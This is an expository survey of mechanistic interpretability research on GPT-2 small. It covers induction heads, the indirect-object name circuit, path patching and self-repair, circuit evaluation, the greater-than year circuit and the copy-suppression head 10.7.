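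"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests whether these heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. It measures this ability by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose sharply early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursley" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

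To test whether induction heads caused the jump, the team changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token. This made a previous-token head unnecessary, so one layer was enough for induction. The jump then appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in two-layer models. The team also disabled heads one at a time in the small models. In those without MLPs, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

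They had no such ablations for the large models, and only about 15 snapshots of each from training. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

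Olsson and colleagues suggested that the jump may instead be the point at which models first learn to combine layers, in which case other mechanisms could appear at the same time as induction heads. Ablation cannot settle this because, as Barez and colleagues point out, disabling a head in a trained model shows that the model needs the head, not that the head's formation gave the model the ability.

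Some results remained puzzling. The measure of in-context learning reached about the same value in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. In a six-layer attention-only model, disabling one head largely reversed the change that had occurred during the jump, even though it was not an induction head and nobody on the team knew what it did.

### Induction heads in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has five heads that pass the behavioural test, including 5.1 and 5.5 (heads 1 and 5 in layer 5, with both layers and heads numbered from zero). *Talking Heads* (2024) examined how the previous-token head 4.11 affects the keys of 5.5. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, later calculated from the weights how strongly every head in GPT-2 small reads what every earlier head writes. Head 4.11 had the strongest connection of any earlier head to the keys of each of the five induction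 heads. The mechanism from the two-layer models is therefore present in GPT-2, and Wang found it without choosing a behaviour in advance.

The five heads don't do all the copying. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and measured how much better it predicted the copy. Replacing the outputs of the five heads with averages removed 60.8% of this improvement. Wang had also used the weights to sort the heads into groups, and replacing the outputs of the 30-head group that contains all five removed 94.7%. Doing the same to random sets of 30 heads from the same layers typically removed about 2%. The other 25 heads have little effect individually, so ablating one head at a time would miss them. Such redundancy may be why *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found only a weak or non-significant effect from disabling the single top induction head in GPT-2 models.

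Some induction heads that seem redundant may do different jobs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that head 5.1 specializes in patterns where at least two tokens in a row match earlier text, while head 5.5 mostly handles shorter matches. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from inspecting the ten features most associated with each head.

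GPT-2 may also have a second way to do induction, because it adds position embeddings to the residual stream, which Anthropic's models did not. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier GPT-2 head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and that the induction head then attends to the next position. In this version, the earlier head changes the induction head's query rather than its key.

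Induction heads have uses other than copying. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-2 small also uses them when choosing between "Mary" and "John", in a way that surprised the researchers.

### Copying and learning a task

Many people use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task from a few examples, which is more specific than Olsson's measure. A prompt might pair Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then end with Egypt. The answer, Cairo, is not in the prompt, so the model can't produce it by literal copying.

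Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. Adding this output to a run where the examples have shuffled answers often lets the model do the task anyway. In 12 models, including all four sizes of GPT-2, accuracy on tasks presented through examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads intact reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads.

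On Olsson's measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters. In the smallest models, which include GPT-2 small, disabling either type did not have a significantly larger effect than disabling random heads. Much of the disagreement with the earlier work therefore came from using the same name for two different abilities.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, while the reverse never happens. They speculated that copying helps models learn the more complex mechanism. To test how far the two mechanisms depend on each other, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model without counting its errors on the 31.7% of tokens that it could have predicted by induction. This model was 66% less accurate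 than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences, and the sudden jump in training disappeared. But on 34 tasks that require a new answer, it scored 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples never contained the right answer, it did better than the ordinary model, with 22.1% against 15.1%. It still developed a few weak induction heads, so the experiment doesn't show that such tasks can be done without any.

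Models may also perform more than one kind of induction. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe heads that copy whole words or concepts, which models use for tasks such as translating words. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it exactly.

Induction heads still contribute to learning from examples in some models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found that disabling these heads reduced performance on tasks that require learning from examples, especially in models that reuse layers or are grown by duplicating layers. But the hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models now looks too strong, at least for tasks that need more than copying.

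### Why MLPs end the clean algebra

With the attention weights fixed, an attention-only model's output scores are a sum over every path from an input token to the output. A two-layer model with twelve heads per layer has 169 types of path: one that skips all the heads, 24 through one head and 144 through two. Elhage and colleagues found that the paths through two heads had little effect in their model, so they could ignore them. An attention-only model with twelve layers of twelve heads, as in GPT-2 small, would have 13¹² types of path, or about 23 trillion, although many might also have little effect.

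MLPs create a more basic problem, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, so the effects of separate paths can no longer be added together. Suppose one head contributes 3 and another contributes −2 to a ReLU neuron like those in the modular addition networks. The neuron outputs 1, but applying the ReLU to each contribution separately and adding the results gives 3, because the ReLU turns −2 into 0. A head's effect through this neuron therefore depends on what else reaches the neuron on the same text. GPT-2 uses a smoother function than ReLU but has the same problem.

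MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, not counting the lookup tables. Elhage and colleagues expected that people could understand less than a third of the model without understanding its MLPs, because many attention heads interact with them. GPT-2 small's induction heads, for example, affect MLP neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that respond strongly when induction occurs. Disabling the top induction head cut the average activity of one such neuron from about 9 to about 4. An account of induction that covers only the attention heads would omit this effect.

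Elhage and colleagues thought the best way forward was to work out what individual neurons represent, but had little success. They suspected the cause was superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several features.

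## How GPT-2 small picks the right name in a sentence

While MLPs remained hard to interpret, Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research tried to explain a complete behaviour of GPT-2 small through its attention heads. In their task, the model should continue sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a flower to" with "John". The researchers called this indirect object identification, because John is the indirect object of "gave". They focused on attention heads because the task depends on comparing names at different positions.

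The team wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

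A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 of its 144 heads. In an earlier workshop version of their paper, they counted 28.

### From the repeated name to the answer

The model first detects the repeated name at the second "Mary". Duplicate-token heads attend directly from this token to the first "Mary" and add information about the first one's position to the residual stream.

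Induction heads provide the same information less directly, with the help of previous-token heads. They attend from the second "Mary" to "went", the word after the first "Mary". Here their output mainly points to the first "Mary" and signals that the name is a repeat, rather than predicting that "went" comes next.

The model makes its prediction at the final "to", so this information has to reach that position. Four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") move it there by attending from "to" to the second "Mary". Their output changes the queries of the name movers, which would otherwise attend more to the first "Mary". The name movers then attend mostly to "John" and copy it, which raises its score.

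Two negative name movers also attend to "John", but they lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model hedge, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Eight backup name movers matter mostly when the ordinary name movers are missing.

| Class | Heads | Position where they act | Where they mainly attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "Mary" | first "Mary" |
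| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "Mary" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "Mary" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "Mary" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "John" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "John" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

Some heads fit their class only loosely. Head 5.8, for example, gives "went" less than a tenth of its attention, and the team called it a "fuzzy" induction head.

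The S-inhibition heads could be steering the name movers away from the name "Mary" or away from the place where "Mary" first stood. To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from altered sentences and copied them into the original run. In one altered version, John and Mary swapped places in the opening clause, which reversed the information about position but left Mary as the repeated name. A simple formula fitted the results with an average error of 7%:

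logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

"Position" is 1 if the signal points to the first "Mary" and −1 if it points to "John". "Name" is 1 for "Mary", 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "John". When the position is wrong and the name is right, the formula gives −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, which means the model preferred "Mary". GPT-2 small therefore relies mostly on avoiding a place in the sentence, which isn't quite the rule a person would use.

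### How path patching traced the heads

When a researcher patches a head's activity, the change spreads to everything downstream. This shows that the head matters, but not which later components it acts through. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to test one connection at a time. To find out whether head 8.6 directly affects the query of name mover 9.9, for example, they would proceed as follows:

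1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a flower to". Save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving 8.6 its output from the altered sentence and holding every other head at its original output. Record the query that 9.9 would now compute.
3. Run the original sentence once more with only this query replaced, let everything after it proceed normally, and measure the logit difference.

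Because the other heads' outputs stay fixed in step 2, any change in the query comes from head 8.6, either directly or through the MLPs in between. If the logit difference falls, the connection helps the model find the right name.

The team started at the output and worked backwards. They first tested every head's direct effect on the final scores and found the three name movers and the two negative name movers. To check that the name movers copy names, they passed names through each head's OV matrix and converted the result into scores. For the name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

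They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. They traced the values of the S-inhibition heads to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the keys of the induction heads to heads 2.2 and 4.11. For lack of time, the team left some checks undone, such as examining the weights of the duplicate-token heads to confirm that these heads copy information about position.

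### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at positions where those heads had no assigned role, so the circuit kept only 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. They left the MLPs running. The logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

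A cruder circuit with no backup or negative heads came even closer, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's. Leaving out the negative heads raises the logit difference and leaving out the backup heads lowers it, so the two omissions can cancel. A circuit can therefore match the model's average logit difference while lacking parts that the model uses.

Completeness is a harder test, in which the researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and check that both get worse by the same amount. If the circuit lacks a backup mechanism, the full model should lose less performance. The circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but it failed when they searched for the most damaging sets by adding one head at a time. The largest gap between the logit differences of the circuit and the full model was 3.09, almost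 as much as the circuit's entire effect. One of these sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because the sets mixed several classes, the researchers could not tell what the circuit was missing.

The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is necessary. For each head, the team found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This is a low threshold, and two backup heads only just met it.

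### Why removing the name movers changes so little

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers to see whether they had missed any, and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching, other heads were now raising the score of the right name, and even 10.7, a negative name mover, was helping.

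Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes ablation misleading. The name movers have the largest direct effect on the right answer in the intact model, but someone who only removed them and looked at the output would conclude that they hardly matter.

The team guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that later layers also compensate for missing attention layers in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that models of various sizes and families also compensate for missing individual heads on ordinary text, though usually only partially.

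GPT-2 small's self-repair occurs partly because the negative heads have less to suppress once the name movers are removed. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair in this task. The backup heads appear to work differently.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of these heads don't switch on at all. In their account, a compensating component acts as a counterweight that opposes another component all the time, and ablation merely removes what it was opposing. They describe its contribution to the right answer as

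contribution = own + γλ

A head's contribution to the logit difference is own + γλ, where own and γ are fixed numbers and λ is the strength of the signal from the component under study. λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when it is reversed. Suppose a head has own = 1 and γ = −1.5. It lowers the logit difference by 0.5 in the normal run and raises it by 1 after the ablation. A researcher who compares only these two runs will think that the head began compensating for the ablation, although the same linear formula gives its contribution in both.

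Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads of GPT-2 small's name circuit. Seven followed such a line, all with a negative γ. Their main evidence comes from four larger models that judged statements true or false, where 68 of 81 components had a reliable slope. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well. These results make self-repair less mysterious, though three GPT-2 heads did not fit. They also give researchers a reason to vary a signal gradually, since they cannot tell from a single ablation whether a component is a counterweight or switches on.

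### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 small picks the wrong name in just under 1% of these sentences. A good explanation of the model should get those sentences wrong too, but *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that the 2022 circuit usually gets them right.

With everything outside the circuit replaced by averages, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Choosing between the two names at random would have matched about half of the errors. With random replacements instead of averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors but lost some of the correct answers. Three automated methods for finding circuits had the same weakness, even though they search for circuits that match the model's full output and not just the right answer. Errors are so rare in this task that they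 hardly affect an average score.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts. They added 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit and tested it on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong. The larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of these errors, up from 14.2%, and its agreement with the model on the other sentences fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Circuits with random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors.

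The additions reproduced 137 more errors, many of them influenced by the object in the sentence. The researchers altered what the added heads read from the object's position, as if "gave a bone to" had been "gave a snack to". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. In 68 of those 107, the correction disappeared when the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed. So the object can affect which name these heads suppress, even though John and Mary have the same roles whether she gives him a bone or a snack. Nobody knows what about the object causes this. In 35 of the 137 cases, a separate effect was enough to produce the error. Heads in the first layer changed the representation of the right name, so the name movers attended to it less.

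These 63 additions show that the 2022 circuit accounts well for how the model usually succeeds but poorly for how it picks a name in difficult cases. A quarter of the errors are still unexplained.

### Why three heads can be enough

In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (November 2026), He, Wu and colleagues reported that three heads are enough for the same task in GPT-2 small. Their test uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the repeated name, such as "Mary gave a flower to" and "John gave a flower to" after the same opening. They run the model on the first sentence but replace some heads' outputs with those from the final "to" of the second. The swap succeeds if the model now prefers "Mary", the right answer to the second sentence.

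Researchers selected the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tried all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 sentence pairs. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time was heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They also tried every single head and every pair among all 144 heads, and none came close to that success rate.

All three are S-inhibition heads from the 2022 circuit, so this result supports the older account. The numbers differ because Wang and colleagues looked for all the heads the model needs to produce the answer when every other head is disabled, whereas He and colleagues looked for the fewest heads that can redirect the answer while everything else keeps working. In their test, the duplicate-token and induction heads have already processed the second sentence, and the three swapped heads carry the result. The name movers then use that result to copy the name, so the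 three heads can redirect the answer but still need the other heads to produce it.

The study also included five models that a Stanford project had trained with GPT-2 small's architecture but different random starting weights. The table shows the success rate of the best set of each size.

| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
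| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

The five Stanford models are more alike than they look from their head numbers, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary and every pair has one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately on different data, so random differences in starting weights may not explain why it differs from the Stanford models.

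Ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, are better evidence that chance matters. All ten used the same recipe and ended with accuracies between 91% and 99%, but they needed different numbers of heads. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the last run, the smallest set the researchers found had five. The circuit also changed during training. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, the best single head's success rate fell from 93% to 29% while accuracy on the task stayed at 94% or higher. A circuit diagram may therefore describe only one copy of a model at one moment, and nobody can tell from the model's accuracy whether the diagram is out of date.

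Models that use different heads could still represent the information in similar ways. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes small sets of directions in the activations, called cores, that carry the choice of name in three sizes of GPT-2 and three newer models. Flipping the activity along these directions reversed the choice in all six. But the models differed in where the information was concentrated. Removing the core at the repeated name was enough to reduce GPT-2 small's performance to about chance. With the smallest cores, the other models fell that far only when the researchers also removed the core at the final token.

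### What it costs to be sure

GPT-2 small's three heads clear the 90% threshold by only half a percentage point. At a threshold of 91%, the same model would have needed four heads. He and colleagues wanted to know how many trials it takes to establish such a claim reliably. On average, the number is at least

log(1/α) / D

where α is the accepted risk of confirming a false claim. D is the information that each trial provides for telling the actual network apart from the most similar network for which the claim is false. For a set of heads with a success rate μ just above the threshold τ, D is approximately (μ − τ)² / 2τ(1 − τ). Halving the gap therefore makes the claim four times as expensive to confirm.

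With a 5% risk, the formula gives a minimum of about 19,000 trials for GPT-2 small's three heads, but the team's procedure typically took about 94,000. It took 391 trials for the model with seed 81, whose best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time.

Researchers commonly take a quicker approach, testing many candidate circuits on the same batch of prompts and reporting the best score. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. This approach accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and 16% of the time even with 2,000.

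The procedure also worked outside GPT-2. He and colleagues wrote down claims about seven newer language models and how much testing they expected each one to need, then confirmed 220 of the 223 claims they tested. But a certificate covers only how often a particular swap succeeds. It cannot confirm that the S-inhibition heads transmit a position, or any other interpretation of what the heads do.

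### Choosing between two circuits

Researchers often use a faithfulness score to choose among candidate circuits. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this is a reliable way to find the better circuit in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They took published circuits, including the name circuit, and swapped some of their connections for others to make versions of the same size. For each pair of circuits, they compared the faithfulness scores with how often each circuit gave the model's answer on new sentences.

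On the name task, the score ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 6.1% of pairs when the researchers used random replacements, 19.5% when they used zeros, and 24.7% when they used averages. When one of the two circuits was the published one, the rate with averages was 33.9%. The problem also affected circuits from four automated search methods. Across four tasks in pretrained language models, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, even with random replacements. A better search method would not solve this, because the search may already have found the better circuit and rejected it.

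Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from components outside it, and replacing those signals changes the conditions in which the circuit works. A circuit may score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. To test this, the team selected 100 cases in which the score had led to the wrong choice and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that reversed the choice when restored, and the reversal held on new sentences.

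They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each case, so this doesn't show that any particular restoration is the correct one. They always used random replacements to test the circuits on new sentences, so their measure of which circuit is better also depends on an intervention. Some of the higher error rates with averages and zeros may therefore reflect the difference between two kinds of replacement. There is no neutral way to run a circuit on its own, because someone has to choose what the rest of the model contributes. The 87% figure for the 2022 circuit also depends on such a choice, which was to use averages over sentences with three unrelated names.

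### What the name circuit leaves out

Lee and Trott complained that nobody had explained why GPT-2 predicts a name at all. That gap follows from how Wang and colleagues set up the experiment. Their averages came from sentences with the same structure, so they removed information about which name was right but kept anything common to all the sentences, including the fact that a name should come next. The logit difference also compares only the two names. GPT-2 gave the right name an average probability of 49%, and the circuit doesn't explain how the model distributed the rest.

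The task also depends on the MLPs. Removing the first one made the model rate the wrong name as more likely. Removing any one of the other eleven had little effect, but removing all eleven reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. The team left the role of the MLPs to later work. It also did not know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary".

Small changes to the sentence pattern can produce cases that the explanation does not cover. If John also appears twice, for example because "John had a good day" is inserted before the last clause, looking for a repeated name no longer identifies the right one. Wang and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on such sentences, and it preferred the wrong name in 23% of them. When the inserted sentence was about Mary, the rate was 0.4%. The team based this successful prediction on the circuit, but admitted that someone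 could have thought of it without one. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "John" as well, which their analysis did not cover.

Some researchers have since looked for simpler circuits in models trained so that most of their weights are zero. GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, was already harder to explain. Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affected the choice of name, but some of them did not attend to the names.

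## How GPT-2 small compares years, and what one of its attention heads does

The name circuit consists of attention heads and leaves the MLPs unexplained. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) chose a task in which the MLPs do most of the computation. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should predict a two-digit number greater than 32.

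The researchers generated 10,000 such sentences with different start years and 120 nouns, including "dynasty" and "pilgrimage". They scored the model by adding up the probabilities of all valid end years and subtracting those of all invalid ones:

probability difference = Σ p(y > start) − Σ p(y ≤ start)

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%, and its top prediction was always valid. The probabilities dropped again 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because the model had learned how long wars and dynasties usually last.

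### From the start year to the end year

Hanna and colleagues used path patching, as in the study of the name circuit. In their altered sentences, the start year ended in 01. A patched component that normally carries "32" carries "01" instead, so the model gives more probability to years that are too early.

Working backwards from the output, they found that the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 had the largest direct effects, along with head 9.1. An MLP cannot get information from other positions in the text, so attention heads have to move the start year to it. Seven heads do this (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1). At the end of the sentence they attend to "32", and when the researchers converted the heads' outputs into token scores, "32" scored highest. Since "32" would be a wrong answer, the heads only supply the number and the MLPs do the comparison.

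MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of all years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises roughly the first fifty of them. MLP 8 works mainly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct effect on the output reduced performance by 14%, while patching its effect through the other MLPs reduced it by 39%. For MLP 10, the figures were 56% and 16%.

To test the whole circuit, the team gave everything outside it the altered sentences. The probability difference was 72.7%, or about 89% of the full model's. When they altered the circuit's input and left the rest alone, the difference was −36.6%, so the model preferred invalid years. A longer version goes back to the input tokens and adds three heads in the first layer and MLPs 0 to 3. It scored 71.5%, but the team left the queries of the seven later heads intact, so this version doesn't explain how those heads find the start year.

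Other researchers have found circuits for the same task with different methods. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) describes one that contains 5.5% of the model's nodes and is more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even ones containing around 60% of the model. The lists of heads sometimes differ. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) identifies 0.1 and 1.5 as the heads that encode the year, but 1.5 is in neither version of Hanna's circuit.

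### What the neurons do

Hanna and colleagues also looked inside MLP 10. If s is the start year and y a possible end year, neuron i adds

aᵢ(s) × uᵢ(y)

to the score of y. The neuron's activity aᵢ depends on the start year, but its weights fix the pattern uᵢ. A single neuron can therefore make its pattern stronger or weaker, but cannot move the cutoff from 32 to 63 when the start year changes. Many neurons together can, because different start years activate them in different proportions.

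The team patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 separately and found that most had almost no effect on the task. Of the ten most important, one always raised the scores of later years, while another lowered the scores of all years when the start year was near the end of the century. Added together, the ten roughly favoured years after the start year, and the top 100 or 200 did so more sharply. This shows how the comparison can be spread across neurons, but not why each neuron responds to particular start years. Hanna and colleagues said they had no conclusive answer as to how the MLPs compute greater-than. Researchers have since used the task to test transcoders, which replace an MLP with parts meant to be easier to interpret.

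The inputs to the MLPs were arranged along a curve in order of the start year. A similar arrangement was central to the algorithm in the modular addition networks, but in GPT-2, removing the dimensions that contained the curve made little difference. Erasing all the information about the year that a linear method could read from the heads' outputs reduced the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%. GPT-2 may use this arrangement, but the experiments do not show that it does.

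### Where else the circuit is active

The same circuit handles some other prompts. With everything outside it patched, it recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences where something "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on price ranges such as "$1732 to $17". On a rising list of years, it recovered only 67.8%. Adding one MLP and two heads raised this to 90.3%.

GPT-2 small also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. If the war "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the answer should be at most 32, but the model still predicts larger numbers. It makes the same mistake with dates BC, which count down. The circuit accounts for more than 90% of performance on both kinds of prompt, so it explains these errors too. "1732 is smaller than 17" should be followed by a number larger than 32, but there the model repeats 32 and relies on a different set of heads and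 MLPs.

A person who understood "greater than" would not make these mistakes. Hanna and colleagues therefore placed the mechanism somewhere between memorization and general mathematical ability. The MLPs might contain something like a lookup table listing the later years for each start year, and the circuit diagram would look the same either way.

### One head on ordinary text

In the name task, head 10.7 lowered the score of the right answer, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues examined what this head does on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that its main role is to prevent the model from repeating words inappropriately. It works in three steps:

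1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights fit this account. The team calculated how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change the model's scores. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own score was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The team also checked where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was an earlier copy of that token. The head also suppresses closely related tokens, such as "prison" after "prisons".

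This explains the head's odd behaviour in the name task. Once the name movers predict "John", a name that is already in the sentence, head 10.7 suppresses it. The same mechanism also explains its part in self-repair. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the head also works against the induction heads. Its seemingly special role in the name task is therefore an instance of a more general one.

### How much of head 10.7 is explained

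The team tested their account by deleting everything in the head that it didn't mention. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowered the score of the token the head was attending to. They then measured how far the model's probabilities moved from their normal values, using a standard measure called KL divergence, and compared this with replacing the whole head's direct effect on the output by an average:

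share explained = 1 − (change with the reduced head) / (change with the averaged head)

The result was 76.9%. On the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most, it was 88.1%.

The team's other tests make these figures look less impressive. The same procedure preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so 50% is a better baseline for the 76.9% than zero. The team also measured how much the head changed the model's loss on each token. The account explained only 45% of the average size of these changes, regardless of direction, but 82% of the net change in loss.

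In a further, stricter test of where the head attends, the team left its output alone but calculated its attention to each earlier token only from how strongly the model was predicting that token. This recovered 25% of the head's effect. They raised the figure to 61% by including related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 in all. Something else in the head's queries matters, but the team did not know what it represents.

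So the account describes what head 10.7 mostly does, but is much less precise about when and how strongly. The researchers also did not settle why training produces such a head. Removing its direct effect makes GPT-2 small slightly underconfident instead of slightly overconfident, which fits the idea that the head hedges the model's predictions. But the head might also have formed to correct indiscriminate copying by earlier layers.

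### Explaining a task and explaining a component

The year circuit explains what some components of GPT-2 small do with one kind of text, while *Copy Suppression* explains much of what one component, head 10.7, does across all kinds of text. The year circuit does not cover what head 8.11 does in sentences without years, and the account of head 10.7 does not explain why earlier layers predicted "love".

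Working on whole columns reduces the risk of mistaking one use of a component for its purpose. This is practical for head 10.7 because a single description covers most of what it does. Such heads seem to be rare. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* estimates that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads have several unrelated roles. Researchers are also more likely to study heads that are easy to understand. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread recommends finding interesting heads by looking for extreme values on various measures, because heads with such values are often interpretable. This is a sensible way to choose what to study, but success with these heads is weak evidence that the rest will be equally easy.

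### Other behaviours with partial explanations

*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) has some of the best evidence among the smaller studies. It examined prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which should continue with "WVZ". The researchers invented 800 acronyms so that the model could not have memorized them. Four "letter mover" heads, 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4, attend to the capital letter of the relevant word and copy it. Four others help pass on information about the previous letter. When the researchers replaced all other heads with averages, the model performed as well as it did with every head intact.

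The team also found that the letter movers distinguish the words by position, partly using how strongly each word attends to the start of the text. Later words generally attend to it less. When the researchers swapped these attention values and the position embeddings between the first and third words, the first letter the model predicted tended to come from the third word. But every prompt had the same format, and the score compared only capital letters. The circuit therefore explains which capital letter GPT-2 predicts next, but not why it predicts a capital letter at all.

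Evidence for a pronoun circuit is more limited. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that other researchers ran its search program on prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which should continue with "he". Heads 4.3 and 6.0 move information from the name to "is", where MLP 7 processes it, and heads 9.7 and 10.9 carry the result to the output. The researchers confirmed that the heads attend to the expected words, but the paper presents this as qualitative evidence. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) used three search methods to find components responsible for gender bias in GPT-2 small, then reduced the bias by retraining only those components. This practical use of localization doesn't require knowing what each component computes.

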